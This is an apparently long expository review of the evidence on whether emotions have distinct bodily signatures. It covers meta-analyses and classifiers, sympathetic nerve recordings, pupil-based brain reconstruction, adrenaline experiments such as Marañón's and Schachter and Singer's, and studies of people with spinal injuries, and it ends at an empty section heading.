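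To compare the hypotheses, Siegel and colleagues pooled laboratory studies of adults published between 1950 and 2013. The number of studies is 202 in the abstract but 204 in the body of the paper. The analysis used 739 measured changes from baseline, covering anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and neutral conditions. According to the abstract, the average rose for 59.4% of the autonomic variables. The detailed results show reliable changes in 22 (about 63%) of the 35 combinations of emotion and measurement that had enough data.

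The table gives some of these average changes in standard deviations. A dash means that fewer than four results were available.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Diastolic pressure | Breathing rate | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | – | – | – | 0.48 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
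| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Three of these averages are not reliably different from zero: heart rate in disgust, diastolic pressure in fear and systolic pressure in happiness. Skin conductance responses fit Cannon's picture best, because they rise by about half a standard deviation in all five emotions. Systolic pressure rose by 0.32 even in the neutral conditions, so some of the rise in the other conditions may come from taking part in an experiment.

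A rough calculation shows how little heart rate can help to identify an emotion. If readings are normally distributed with the same spread in each state, a rise of 0.52 standard deviations would let an observer tell an angry person's heart rate from a resting one about 60% of the time. Anger and fear differ by only 0.03, which gives an accuracy of less than 51%. Comparing each person with their own baseline could make anger easier to tell from rest, but it would help much less in telling anger from fear, because both raise heart rate by almost the same amount on average.

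Breathing rate looks more promising, but the figure for anger comes from only five results with 109 participants, and those results vary widely. The difference in diastolic pressure is in the same direction as Ax's finding and may be real. However, the estimate for fear is imprecise, and in a rough comparison using the published margins of error, the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold.

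The true averages could be even smaller if publication bias inflated these estimates. When Siegel and colleagues modelled a strong preference for publishing significant results, the overall effect shrank by 26% for fear and 53% for sadness.

Siegel and colleagues conclude that none of the average changes is specific to a single emotion. They add that anger and fear supplied more than half of their data, so the analysis should have detected a consistent difference between the two. That argument holds for heart rate, with 86 results for anger and 37 for fear, but not for total peripheral resistance, which is the best candidate for telling fear from anger and the measurement on which Kreibig's distinction depends. Although the analysis is the largest in the field, it has only one resistance result for fear. Its eight results for anger show a fairly consistent rise of 0.74.

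### Weak inductions or real variation

Results for the same emotion varied widely between studies. For anger, about 38% of the variance in the measured changes came from sampling error, 53% from differences between studies, and 9% from differences between measurements within a study. For fear, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%.

Levenson argues that laboratory emotions are often too weak to produce the full bodily pattern. A photograph of a snake may barely frighten anyone, and a recording may miss the few seconds when a person is afraid. He also objects that experiments measure too few organs, especially neglecting the stomach and gut. On this view, strong, real emotions outside the laboratory should produce clear patterns, and the overlap between averages is due more to the experiments than to emotion itself.

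Siegel and colleagues tested parts of this explanation by checking whether the results depended on the method, length or quality of the induction, the quality of the recording, or whether researchers asked participants what they had felt. They also looked at the kind of people tested. None of these groups of factors explained more than about 5% of the variance for any emotion. If poor methods caused most of the disagreement, these factors would probably have explained more of it.

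But the checks were coarse. Too few studies reported how intensely people felt the emotion, so Siegel and colleagues could not test whether patterns become clearer as the emotion gets stronger, as Levenson's argument implies they should. In studies of fear, the estimated change in heart rate was −0.06 for students and 0.83 for members of the wider community, a larger gap than any difference between emotions in the heart rate column of the table. This suggests that something important was not measured. Perhaps the students were less frightened, or the community studies used more frightening methods.

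Barrett and Quigley would expect most of the variation to remain even if the inductions were perfect. In *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, on the same website, Barrett argues that the autonomic nervous system evolved to help the body move, not to produce emotions. The response should therefore depend on the action a situation calls for. James made a similar point when he wrote that fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear.

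The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. According to Kreibig, he argues that emotions have distinct goals, so each needs its own bodily preparation. Researchers have observed this preparation in paralysed animals, so it is more than a by-product of movement. Stemmler's 2004 meta-analysis found considerable differences between fear and anger, although Siegel and colleagues stress how much variation it also found.

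Both sides connect the autonomic response to action, but they disagree about how reliably an emotion goes with one kind of action. People who are afraid may flee, but they may also freeze, hide, argue or give a speech, so a measurement of preparation for flight may not reliably identify fear. Kreibig suggests that a very close threat may produce immobility, which could explain why the heart slows in some fear experiments.

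The pooled data cannot settle this, because differences between study averages are not differences between one person's episodes of fear. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments deliberately varied the details of the situation, and they knew of none that had looked for different autonomic responses to the same emotion in the same situation. They have strong evidence that results vary. Their claim that the variation serves a purpose is plausible, but these studies don't test it directly.

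### Combining several measurements

Judging by the averages in the table, no single measurement separates the five emotions. A combination of measurements might, as the ten-channel example illustrates, so researchers have also trained classifiers on several measurements at once.

Siegel and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary best separating two groups, for each of the 15 pairs among five emotions and the neutral condition. They then combined these to choose one of the six labels. They trained the system on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing.

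Using all the measurements together, the system labelled 76 of 241 cases correctly, or 31.5%. Guessing evenly among the six labels would give 16.7%, but always answering "anger" would give 31.1%, only one fewer correct answer than the system, because 75 of the cases were anger.

This comparison slightly understates the classifier's performance, because always answering "anger" would never identify any other category. The classifier's average success rate across the six categories is about 25%, against 16.7% for either kind of guessing. So it may have found some information, but very little that separated fear from anger. It labelled 11 of the 37 fear cases as anger and only four as fear.

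Each case in this test was a study's average result, not a recording from one person. More than half of the values were missing because most studies took only a few measurements. Siegel and colleagues filled the gaps with an algorithm that assumes a few underlying factors drive all the measurements. They checked that the data roughly fitted this assumption, but the method could still have removed fine differences between emotions. The test is good evidence that published averages don't separate neatly by emotion, but much weaker evidence about what a full set of recordings from one person could reveal.

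Experiments that take many measurements from the same people have done better. In 2010 Chad Stephens, Israel Christie and Bruce Friedman used music and films to induce emotions in 49 students, and classified 44.6% of the observations correctly from autonomic measurements. In 2013 Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar reached 58.0% with heart, skin, breathing and stomach recordings. Guessing among six or seven equally common categories would be right about 14 to 17% of the time. In Kragel and LaBar's experiment, participants' reports of their feelings identified the emotion more accurately, at 88.2%.

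If the errors were spread evenly, 58% accuracy would correspond to between 0.6 and 0.75 bits of information about the emotion, roughly a quarter of the 2.6 to 2.8 bits needed for perfect identification. At least for these recordings, this counts against the strongest version of Cannon's claim, because the classifier would have performed at chance if the body responded identically to every emotion.

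The classifiers may have learned something other than emotion, though. If each emotion comes with its own films and music, a classifier might pick up the effect of a fast song on breathing, or of a sudden noise on the skin. Testing it on new people wouldn't solve this if they watched and heard the same clips. The classifier would also have to work on new clips, and preferably on emotions that come from memory or real events.

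Siegel and colleagues also report that the patterns distinguishing the emotions in one experiment did not match those in the other, even though both used the same stimuli and methods of induction. This is hard to reconcile with a universal fingerprint. It also counts slightly against the idea that the classifiers merely recognised the clips, since the same clips should have produced similar patterns. The mismatch may have arisen because, with small samples and many related measurements, quite different sets of weights can perform about equally well.

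They also argue that even a successful classifier does not show that all episodes of anger share a bodily state. The classifier can label an episode correctly if it is closer to the average pattern for anger than to the other averages, even if the episode shows none of the changes in that pattern. They compare the average pattern to the average middle-class American family of 2014, which had 3.13 members, though no actual family did.

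This is a good argument against treating an average pattern as the essence of anger. But bodily measurements could still identify anger even if its episodes vary, as long as those episodes differ enough from episodes of other emotions in ways that hold for new people and situations. The evidence that they do is still weak, mainly because the patterns have not carried over well from one experiment to another.

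Siegel and colleagues suggest following individuals with mobile sensors during everyday life. One person might have several recurring bodily patterns of anger that differ from another person's. A classifier trained on a single person could then recognise that person's anger even if no classifier worked for everyone.

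## Nerve recordings: whether the autonomic response is global

Heart rate, blood pressure and sweating show what the organs do during an emotion, but Cannon proposed that the nerves driving those organs discharge as a unit. Physiologists have since tested this by recording directly from the nerves in animals and people.

### Cannon's wiring argument

A sympathetic signal usually passes through two nerve cells on its way from the spinal cord to an organ. The first cell's fibre ends in a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells outside the cord, and the second's runs from there to the organ. A single fibre from the cord may pass through several ganglia and branch onto many cells in each, so Cannon expected any sympathetic signal leaving the cord to spread widely. An ordinary reflex is much more local. If something hurts an animal's left hind foot, that leg lifts and the rest of the body hardly moves.

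Adrenaline should spread the effect further, because the blood carries it to every organ and, in Cannon's account, it acts there just as the nerve impulses do. Cannon also thought it would prolong the response after the nerves had started it.

Cannon claimed a global response only for the sympathetic division, not for the whole autonomic system. Parasympathetic fibres mostly connect to cells in or near one organ, and he expected them to control organs separately.

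Branching lets one fibre reach many cells, but this doesn't prove that the autonomic response is global, because those cells may all do the same job. A fibre that branched only onto cells supplying the blood vessels of muscles, for example, could affect a large part of the body without affecting the sweat glands or the gut.

### Separate pathways

Later anatomists and physiologists found that sympathetic fibres are organised much like this. Jänig (2022), in *The Final Autonomic Pathway and its Analysis*, describes the two-cell chains as the building blocks of the autonomic system. Each type of target tissue has its own chain, or sometimes two, with a characteristic pattern of reflexes. Blood vessels and sweat glands are almost everywhere in the body, so the pathways that serve them are system-wide, but each pathway still has a specific function.

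Physiologists identify a pathway's reflexes by recording from fibres that lead to a known tissue while they stimulate the animal. *Differential control of efferent sympathetic activity revisited* reproduces recordings from cats whose bladders the experimenters had stretched. In a cat with an intact spinal cord, the fibres that narrow blood vessels in the skin and those that do so in muscle responded in opposite directions. In a cat whose spinal cord had been cut some time before, both sets of fibres became more active. These recordings come from individual animals, but they suggest that the brain normally makes the two pathways respond differently, and that the unit discharge Cannon described is closer to how the spinal cord responds without the brain.

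Even within the adrenal glands, different nerve fibres control the cells that release adrenaline and the cells that release the related hormone noradrenaline. *Differential control of efferent sympathetic activity revisited* reports that when experimenters gave a drug that starves tissues of usable glucose, the fibres to the adrenaline cells became more active and the fibres to the noradrenaline cells became less active. The blood still carries both hormones everywhere, but their proportions can change.

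The signals separate before they reach the ganglia. *Revisiting differential control of sympathetic outflow by the rostral ventrolateral medulla* examines a brainstem region that helps control blood pressure. This region influences the nerves to the adrenal glands and those to the abdominal organs through different chemical receptors. The two sets of nerves also differ in the balance of connections from this region to the two sides of the spinal cord.

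There is also genetic evidence. Researchers have sorted the sympathetic cells of the chest region in mice into seven classes by the genes they use, five that signal with noradrenaline and two with acetylcholine. Ernsberger, Deller and Rohrer (2021), in *The sympathies of the body*, suggest that some of these genes may help each class connect to the right cells, though most of the code that guides these connections is still unknown.

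By 2001, Morrison had enough evidence to reject the older picture of the sympathetic system as a "monolithic effector" in *Differential control of sympathetic outflow*. He describes many output channels that the brain can activate or inhibit in different combinations, only one of which is the response to danger. He also proposes that a reflex input reaches several groups of control cells at once but affects some more strongly than others. If so, a single event could raise activity in many channels by different amounts. Someone who, like Cannon, recorded only whether each organ's activity rose or fell could easily mistake this for a unit discharge.

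Cannon was partly right. Ernsberger and colleagues acknowledge that sympathetic nerves respond in parallel to many stimuli. Suffocation, severe cold and a fight may well activate most of these nerves together. But nerves that can act together in an emergency don't have to do so the rest of the time. *The Traditional Autonomic Narrative Misleads Yet Persists* (2026) argues that Cannon generalized from a few vivid cases, and that textbooks still teach his generalization.

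### Recording from a human nerve

Researchers can record sympathetic activity in awake people with microneurography. They push a fine tungsten needle through the skin and into a nerve, often the one that passes the outer side of the knee. The needle's tip picks up electrical impulses from nearby fibres. *Autonomic nervous system correlates in movement observation and motor imagery* credits Wallin's research teams with being among the first to develop the method.

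A nerve contains many bundles, some serving muscle and others serving skin. In *Differential control of sympathetic outflow to muscle and skin*, McCarthy, Datta and colleagues (2024) identified the type of bundle by passing a small current through the needle. They checked this by stretching the muscle or tapping its tendon, and by lightly stroking the skin. They then recorded spontaneous bursts of impulses from sympathetic fibres. In a muscle bundle, these bursts come from fibres that narrow blood vessels and help to control blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next. In a skin bundle, they come from fibres to blood vessels, sweat glands and hairs.

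An unexpected loud noise produces a burst of activity in the sympathetic nerves to skin but not in those to muscle, while holding a full breath produces a sustained increase in the nerves to muscle but not in those to skin. Cannon's idea that the sympathetic system discharges as a unit cannot easily explain either result. McCarthy and colleagues used these responses as a further check on which nerves they were recording. The evidence would be circular if this were the only check, but they had already identified the nerve bundle by methods that don't depend on sympathetic activity.

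In the same experiment, the researchers found much less separation during longer stress. Volunteers squeezed a handgrip, held a hand in ice water, and repeatedly subtracted seven from a number while the researchers harassed them. They also took the Stroop test, in which the meaning of a colour word conflicts with the colour of its ink. The researchers counted nerve impulses over 50 heartbeats. The table shows how the group average changed from before each task to its later part. The heart rate and blood pressure figures come from the sessions that recorded muscle supply.

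| Task | Muscle supply | Skin supply | Heart rate | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgrip | +2% | +26% | +17% | +18% |
| Ice water | +38% | +20% | +7% | +20% |
| Mental arithmetic | +138% | +138% | +14% | +10% |
| Stroop test | +6% | −4% | +6% | +7% |

The muscle supply showed statistically significant increases in the first three tasks, and the skin supply showed none in the full group. The averages don't support reading this difference as evidence of separate control. Both supplies rose by the same percentage during mental arithmetic. During the handgrip task, a 2% rise in muscle supply was significant while a 26% rise in skin supply was not, probably because the tests depend on how consistently individuals changed and there were fewer skin recordings.

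Skin nerve activity rose significantly during mental arithmetic among "responders", but this is not surprising because the researchers had defined responders as people whose nerve activity rose by at least 10%.

A better test compares the muscle and skin supplies in the same people. Eight volunteers returned for a second session one to four months after the first, and McCarthy and colleagues found no significant difference between their muscle and skin responses. They concluded that a person's two supplies react to stress in the same way. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, particularly for mental arithmetic, where only four people provided both recordings. These tasks don't settle the question, and the noise and breath-holding results are much better evidence that the two supplies are controlled separately.

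The experiment also shows that whether sympathetic activity appears to rise or fall can depend on whether researchers count bursts or individual impulses. Early in the arithmetic task, bursts in the sympathetic nerves supplying muscle fell from 21.2 to 18.8 per minute. Over roughly the same period, the number of individual impulses per 50 heartbeats rose from about 154 to 253.

In patients with heart failure, sympathetic activity increases in the heart before the kidneys and muscles, according to *Sympathetic nerve activity in stress-induced cardiomyopathy*. A doctor who measured sympathetic activity only in a leg muscle could miss the early increase in the heart.

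### Why the usual measures look alike

Emotions may look similar in the laboratory largely because psychologists record from only a few of the sympathetic system's many channels. In *Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System*, Mendes writes that the sympathetic measures common in emotion research, such as heart rate, skin conductance and blood pressure, tend to be highly correlated. Recording several of them may therefore add little information beyond recording one. She also describes skin conductance as very sensitive but not specific, because it rises in states as different as anger and enthusiasm.

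Nerve recordings show that the sympathetic nerves supplying the skin are usually quiet at a comfortable temperature but respond briefly to any arousing stimulus. A sensor on the fingers therefore measures activity in one of the least specific sympathetic pathways. Sympathetic nerves also supply the kidneys, spleen, bone marrow and heat-generating brown fat, but the usual sensors record none of these directly.

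Averaging can hide a pattern even within one nerve. *The Traditional Autonomic Narrative Misleads Yet Persists* compares autonomic nerves with the nerves that move the limbs. The total activity in a limb's nerve can be similar during two very different movements, because the movement depends on which fibres fire and when. The total is therefore a poor guide to what the limb is doing, but researchers routinely describe sympathetic activity only by its overall level, as high or low.

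The autonomic nervous system may therefore be finely organised even if the few measures usually taken from it look uniform. This weakens Cannon's explanation for the similarity between fear and rage. Separate channels make it possible for each emotion to have its own autonomic pattern, but the experiments above don't establish that each one does. They used full bladders, low glucose, loud noises and ice water, and none compared fear with anger. The wide variation that meta-analyses found within each emotion could also come from a finely organised system that adjusts to each situation, as Barrett would expect.

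### The brain's own broadcast system

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute over the *locus coeruleus*, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline. Its fibres spread across the cortex, and they long thought that its cells acted together and sent the same "broadcast signal" everywhere. *Coupling of pupil- and neuronal population dynamics reveals diverse influences of arousal* recounts later work that found groups of cells whose fibres go to different places. The receptors that respond to such signals also vary across the cortex, so even an identical signal could have different effects in different areas.

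In 2018, Nelson Totah and colleagues tested whether locus coeruleus cells send a common signal by recording from many of them at once in anaesthetised rats. Most pairs of cells did not fire in synchrony, and even a painful stimulus did not activate the whole population. The researchers also found small groups of cells that tended to fire together. Anaesthesia may have changed how closely the cells coordinated, but the results are still strong evidence that they don't always act together.

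Arousal nevertheless has brain-wide effects. *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone* used ultrasound to track blood flow in the brains of awake mice. When arousal changed, either spontaneously or after a sensory stimulus, a wave of blood-flow changes spread from deep regions to the cortex. Raising or lowering locus coeruleus activity changed the strength of the blood-flow signal across the brain but left the arousal-linked pattern largely intact. The brain can apparently produce a global pattern without depending on a single source that sends the same signal everywhere.

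### Reconstructing brain activity from the pupil

A brain-wide pattern like this may explain why researchers can model much of the activity in a mouse's cortex from the size of its pupil over time. For their 2025 *Nature* paper on arousal as a "universal embedding", Ryan Raut and colleagues imaged the cortex of awake mice while measuring the diameter of the pupil, which widens with arousal. They tracked the activity of nerve cells, their metabolism and the oxygen in the blood, and could reconstruct much of how all three changed from the pupil's recent history.

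They used a method called *delay embedding*. A photograph of a swing at its lowest point doesn't show which way it is moving, but a second photograph taken just before does. In the same way, a pupil that is 1.0 mm wide now and was 0.9 mm wide a second ago is in a different phase from one that is 1.0 mm wide now and was 1.1 mm wide a second ago. The method works as follows:

1. Record one measurement $y$ at regular intervals. Here it is the diameter of the pupil.
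2. Choose a delay $\tau$. If it is too short, successive values are almost identical and the older ones add little. If it is too long, they may have almost nothing to do with each other.
3. Choose how many values to keep, $m$, and put the current value in a list with the earlier ones:

$$Y(t) = \big[\,y(t),\; y(t-\tau),\; y(t-2\tau),\; \dots,\; y(t-(m-1)\tau)\,\big].$$

4. Treat this list as a point in a space with $m$ dimensions. As time passes, the point traces a path, and moments with the same pupil diameter but different histories fall in different places.
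5. Using recordings that include both the pupil and the cortex, fit a function that converts each point into a pattern of cortical activity. Then test the function on recordings that played no part in fitting it.

Researchers must choose the delay and the number of values to suit the signal. *Local networks from different parts of the human cerebral cortex* used 20 values spaced about 60 milliseconds apart for electrical brain recordings, so each point covered a little over a second. A slower signal, such as the pupil, needs a longer history.

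The result depends on the fitted function, because the pupil's history indicates only where the animal is in a cycle of rising and falling arousal. The researchers fitted the function to earlier images, so it can supply the cortical pattern that usually accompanies that point in the cycle. This works to the extent that a shared process drives slow activity across the brain. Raut, Snyder and colleagues had already argued for such a process in *Global waves synchronize the brain's functional systems with fluctuating arousal* (2021), proposing that travelling waves linked to arousal account for most of the spontaneous fluctuation in human brain scans.

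However, the relation between pupil and brain activity may change. *Decoding the brain state-dependent relationship between pupil dynamics and resting state fMRI* found four groups of trials in anaesthetised rats in which different patterns of brain activity accompanied changes in the pupil. If awake animals vary as much, a function fitted in one condition could fail in another.

These results don't show that researchers can identify an emotion from pupil size. Raut and colleagues did not put the mice into several emotional states and try to tell the states apart. Reconstructing cortical activity well doesn't guarantee success at that task, because the activity that differs between emotions might be a small part of the total. Suppose 90% of the variation in cortical activity follows arousal, arousal rises and falls identically in fear and anger, and only the other 10% differs between them.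 A researcher could then reconstruct 90% of the variation from the pupil and still have to guess which emotion was present.

To find out whether changes in pupil size over time can distinguish fear from anger, researchers would have to induce both emotions at matched levels of arousal and compare the changes.

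## Experiments that raise arousal and ask people what they feel

Researchers can measure a nerve or a pupil directly, but a person having an emotion has only the signals that reach their brain. One way to test James's theory from that person's perspective is to raise arousal artificially, usually with adrenaline, and ask people what they feel. If bodily changes are enough by themselves to produce an emotion, people should feel one they can name after the injection.

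### Marañón's injections

In 1924 the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón published a paper in French about a reaction to adrenaline that most doctors had barely noticed. Its Spanish translation, *Contribución al estudio de la acción emotiva de la adrenalina* (Marañón, 1981), describes how he injected 210 people, most of them patients, with 0.5 to 1 milligram of adrenaline. Their pulse usually rose by 10 to 30 beats a minute. Many turned pale and trembled, and some felt a tight chest or a lump in the throat.

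Only 62 of the participants (about 29%) had what Marañón called an emotional reaction, and in most of these the emotion was incomplete. People said they felt *as if* they were afraid, expecting a great joy, or about to cry without knowing why. One felt as if they had just had a great fright, but was calm. Marañón described this as perceiving the emotion "cold".

A smaller group felt real emotion, generally anguish with tears and sobbing, which rarely lasted more than two or three minutes. Marañón sometimes brought up a sad memory, but at other times one came to mind unprompted. A 21-year-old woman with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, had calmly told him about her sister's illness and death. After half a milligram of adrenaline, the mention of her sister made her sob for four minutes.

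The size of the bodily reaction did not reliably predict the emotion. One woman's pulse rose from 88 to 108 and she felt no emotion. Another woman, whose daughter had died two years earlier, was overcome with grief after the same dose, though her pulse rose only from 88 to 94. Across the series, a rise in blood pressure was more closely associated with the emotional reaction than any other sign was.

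The "as if" reports fit Cannon's view that visceral changes are much the same in different emotions, since one drug reminded some people of fear and others of joy. But Marañón describes no placebo injections, so this was not a controlled experiment. Many of the people who reacted also had an overactive thyroid or another condition that made them emotionally unstable. Healthy people reacted only if they were already frightened, for example before surgery. Marañón warned against drawing any conclusion from the 29%.

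He thought the cold reactions definitively refuted James and Lange, because people noticed the bodily symptoms of emotion and described them accurately but did not feel the emotion. He still thought the body contributed to emotion. In his account, a thought or perception starts the bodily changes, the brain becomes aware of them, and the full emotion arises when this awareness combines with the original thought. An injection causes the bodily changes without the thought.

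Cannon used these results in his objection about adrenaline, and they are a particular problem for Lange's argument. According to Cannon, Lange had argued from the fact that wine, hashish, opium and cold showers alter both the body and the feelings. Adrenaline also alters the body, but it usually has little effect on feelings.

A defender of James could reply that adrenaline does not reproduce the bodily state of fear. It affects many organs at once, in proportions that may never occur naturally, and it does not produce a frightened person's facial expression or posture. The separate sympathetic pathways that physiologists later found make this reply more plausible than it was in 1927. Even so, people who received the injections recognised that their state resembled emotion. Bertrand Russell had the same experience when a dentist gave him an anaesthetic containing adrenaline. In *An Outline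 of Philosophy* (1927), he recalled that he went pale, trembled and felt his heart pound, but was plainly not afraid.

### The Suproxin experiment

The American psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer accepted that arousal is much the same in every emotion, but kept James's idea that emotion requires it. In *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State* (1962), they proposed that arousal determines how strong an emotion is and that the person's understanding of the situation determines which emotion it is. The two-factor theory, as it became known, predicts that people who are aroused without knowing why will look to their surroundings for an explanation and feel whatever emotion the situation suggests. People who know that a drug is making their heart pound already have an explanation, so they should feel much less emotion.

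Schachter and Singer told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin called Suproxin affected vision. The injection was really adrenaline or salt water. There were four groups:

- **Informed.** These students received adrenaline and an accurate warning that their hands might shake, their heart might pound and their face might feel warm.
- **Ignorant.** They received adrenaline and heard that there would be no side effects.
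- **Misinformed.** They received adrenaline and a false warning of numb feet, itching and a slight headache.
- **Placebo.** They received salt water and heard that there would be no side effects.

Each student then waited with an accomplice of the researchers who posed as another participant. In the euphoria condition, the accomplice threw balls of paper at a wastebasket, flew paper aeroplanes and played with a hula hoop. In the anger condition, both men filled in a questionnaire that became more and more insulting. One question was how many men other than the student's father his mother had slept with, and the lowest answer on offer was "4 and under". The accomplice grew angrier, then tore up his copy and walked out. The anger condition had no misinformed group.

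Observers behind a one-way mirror scored each student's behaviour, giving higher scores for more euphoric or angrier conduct. Afterwards the students rated how happy and how irritated they felt, each from 0 to 4. The self-report score is the happiness rating minus the irritation rating, so a higher score means a better mood.

| Group | Euphoria: self-report | Euphoria: behaviour | Anger: self-report | Anger: behaviour |
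|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.98 | 12.7 | 1.91 | −0.18 |
| Ignorant | 1.78 | 18.3 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| Misinformed | 1.90 | 22.6 | – | – |
| Placebo | 1.61 | 16.0 | 1.63 | 0.79 |

In the euphoria condition, the ignorant and misinformed groups both reported a significantly better mood than the informed group. On the main behaviour score, only the difference between the misinformed and informed groups was significant. In the anger condition, the ignorant group behaved significantly more angrily than the informed group, but the difference in self-report was not significant (p = 0.08).

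Comparisons with the placebo group matter most because, in the theory, unexplained arousal adds to the emotion. Only one came out as predicted, with students in the ignorant group behaving more angrily than those in the placebo group. No adrenaline group differed significantly from the placebo group in self-reported mood, in either condition. So what students heard about the injection made a difference, but there is little evidence that the adrenaline did. The misinformed group's results rule out one other explanation, that any warning about side effects spoils people's mood.

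Schachter and Singer replied that some students in the ignorant and misinformed groups had guessed that the injection was causing their symptoms, and that some placebo students had become aroused without any drug. The differences were larger when they left out the students who had guessed. Excluding them is reasonable in principle, but a researcher who decides whom to leave out after seeing the data can easily find a difference that isn't there. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) quotes a later summary in which Schachter's side concedes that the differences between adrenaline and placebo were significant "at best, at borderline levels". In lecture slides from the University of Giessen, the psychologist Drewing calls the experiment a partial confirmation with small effects.

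Another problem with the self-reports is that the average score was positive in every group. Even in the anger condition, students said on average that they were more happy than irritated. Perhaps they didn't want to complain to researchers who were giving them course credit. The ignorant students scored 1.78 with the playful man and 1.39 with the angry one, a small gap on a scale from −4 to 4. The informed students reported a better mood in the anger condition than in the euphoria condition. The students' behaviour partly supports the theory's prediction that people would experience unexplained arousal as anger or euphoria depending on who was with them, but their ratings do not show the same arousal becoming two opposite emotions. Barrett nevertheless writes in *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, a note on her book's website, that people did experience it that way.

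### Replications that found a bad mood

Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the euphoria condition in 1979. Students with unexplained arousal from adrenaline were no more euphoric than students given a placebo, and a larger dose made them feel worse. The same year, Christina Maslach published an experiment that used hypnosis instead of a drug. She suggested to hypnotised students that their hearts would race and their breathing would quicken when they saw a cue, and that they would forget why. Those who forgot reported negative feelings whether the person with them was cheerful or angry, although they acted friendlier towards the cheerful one.

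Schachter and Singer replied that both experiments differed from theirs in important ways, including the instructions and the dose. The objection has some merit, since neither experiment was an exact copy. But an effect that disappears with modest changes to the procedure is a poor basis for a general theory of emotion.

*Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of Emotion* (1984) points out that Schachter's critics Marshall, Zimbardo and Maslach also assumed a generalised state of arousal. They did not claim that each emotion has its own pattern of arousal, but they disagreed with Schachter about how people interpret the general state. If unexplained arousal nearly always feels unpleasant, people can't simply label it with whatever emotion the situation suggests.

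Reisenzein and Stephan suggest that arousal may feel unpleasant because people notice a pounding heart and take it as a sign that something is wrong. They note that when adrenaline does produce an emotion, it is most often anxiety, especially in anxious people and in situations that contain something to worry about. On this view, the person becomes afraid *of* the arousal rather than feeling it as fear. This explanation fits less well with Marañón's patients who burst into tears over a dead relative, because their emotion was about the relative.

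Rainer Reisenzein reviewed twenty years of research on Schachter's theory in *The Schachter Theory of Emotion* (1983). He found no convincing evidence that arousal is necessary for emotion, or that people create emotions by labelling arousal they can't explain. He accepted a weaker claim, that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion a person already has a reason to feel, partly because the person is mistaken about where the arousal came from. Psychologists call this mistake *misattribution*.

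### Bridges and exercise bikes

The best-known example of misattribution is an experiment on a suspension bridge in Canada, about 70 metres above a river. In *Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety* (1974), Dutton and Aron had an attractive woman interview men crossing the bridge and offer them her phone number. Nine of the 18 men who took the number called her, compared with two of the 16 who took it on a low, solid bridge nearby. Dutton and Aron suggested that men on the high bridge had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 40 men acted out a scene with a woman. After a highly emotional scene, the men wrote stories with more sexual imagery and reported a stronger desire to kiss her.

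Men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be bolder about phoning strangers, so the comparison between bridges is weak. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a 1979 paper by Douglas Kenrick and colleagues that reports four further studies. Unpleasant circumstances did not make men more attracted to the woman in any of the four.

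Exercise provides cleaner evidence, because it raises arousal without frightening anyone. In 1975 Joanne Cantor, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed erotic films to men at different times after they rode an exercise bike. Right after the exercise, the men were still aroused and knew it. A few minutes later they were still physically aroused but thought they had recovered, and this was when they reported the most sexual excitement. Once their bodies had recovered, the effect was gone. Leftover arousal was greatest right after the exercise, so its amount can't explain this pattern, but whether the men knew about it can.

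The film in that experiment already gave the men a reason to be excited. *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* tested what happens when nothing in the surroundings suggests an emotion. The researchers brought positive, negative or neutral concepts to people's minds without their noticing. The participants then exercised or sat still, and rated their emotions either at once or after a delay. Those who rated their emotions some time after exercising, when they no longer had an obvious explanation for their arousal, labelled it in line with the concepts they had met earlier. People can apparently use context they aren't aware of to label their arousal.

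### Taking the signal away

If emotion depends on feedback from the body, people who lose much of that feedback should feel less emotion. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist paralysed by a spinal injury, interviewed 25 men with injuries at different levels of the spinal cord. A higher injury stops more of the body from sending signals through the cord to the brain. The men said they felt less anger and fear than before their injuries, and the decline was greatest in those with the highest injuries. One man said he still got angry when he thought he should, but the heat had gone out of it. His description resembles the cold judgement in James's thought experiment about rage.

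Hohmann's results depended on men comparing their present feelings with what they remembered from before the injury, and he knew what the theory predicted. Some emotional responses had also grown stronger, such as getting tearful at partings. When Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal injuries to other wheelchair users and to people without disabilities, they found a much smaller difference than Hohmann had. Many of those with spinal injuries reported intense emotions, and some reported stronger fear than before.

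Reisenzein and Stephan give most weight to laboratory experiments that induced emotions in people with spinal injuries and in similar people without them. Most of these found no significant difference in what the two groups felt. The samples tend to be small, so a moderate loss of feeling could have gone undetected. A spinal injury also leaves the vagus nerve and the face connected to the brain, so both can still provide feedback.

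In pure autonomic failure, the autonomic nerves degenerate, and the heart and blood vessels no longer respond normally to stress. Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan (2001) reported that patients with this disease had slightly blunted feelings. But Heims and colleagues (2004) found that such patients did about as well as healthy people on tests of social judgement and decision-making. Similarly, Reisenzein and Stephan report that beta-blockers, which block some of adrenaline's effects on the heart, don't usually weaken emotions in healthy people. These drugs do help some patients with panic attacks or stage fright, probably because the racing heart is part of what frightens them.

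Autonomic feedback therefore seems unnecessary for most emotion. It may add some intensity, but people with very little of it can still tell whether they are angry or afraid, so they must be using something other than the state of their organs.

### A faster heartbeat in mice

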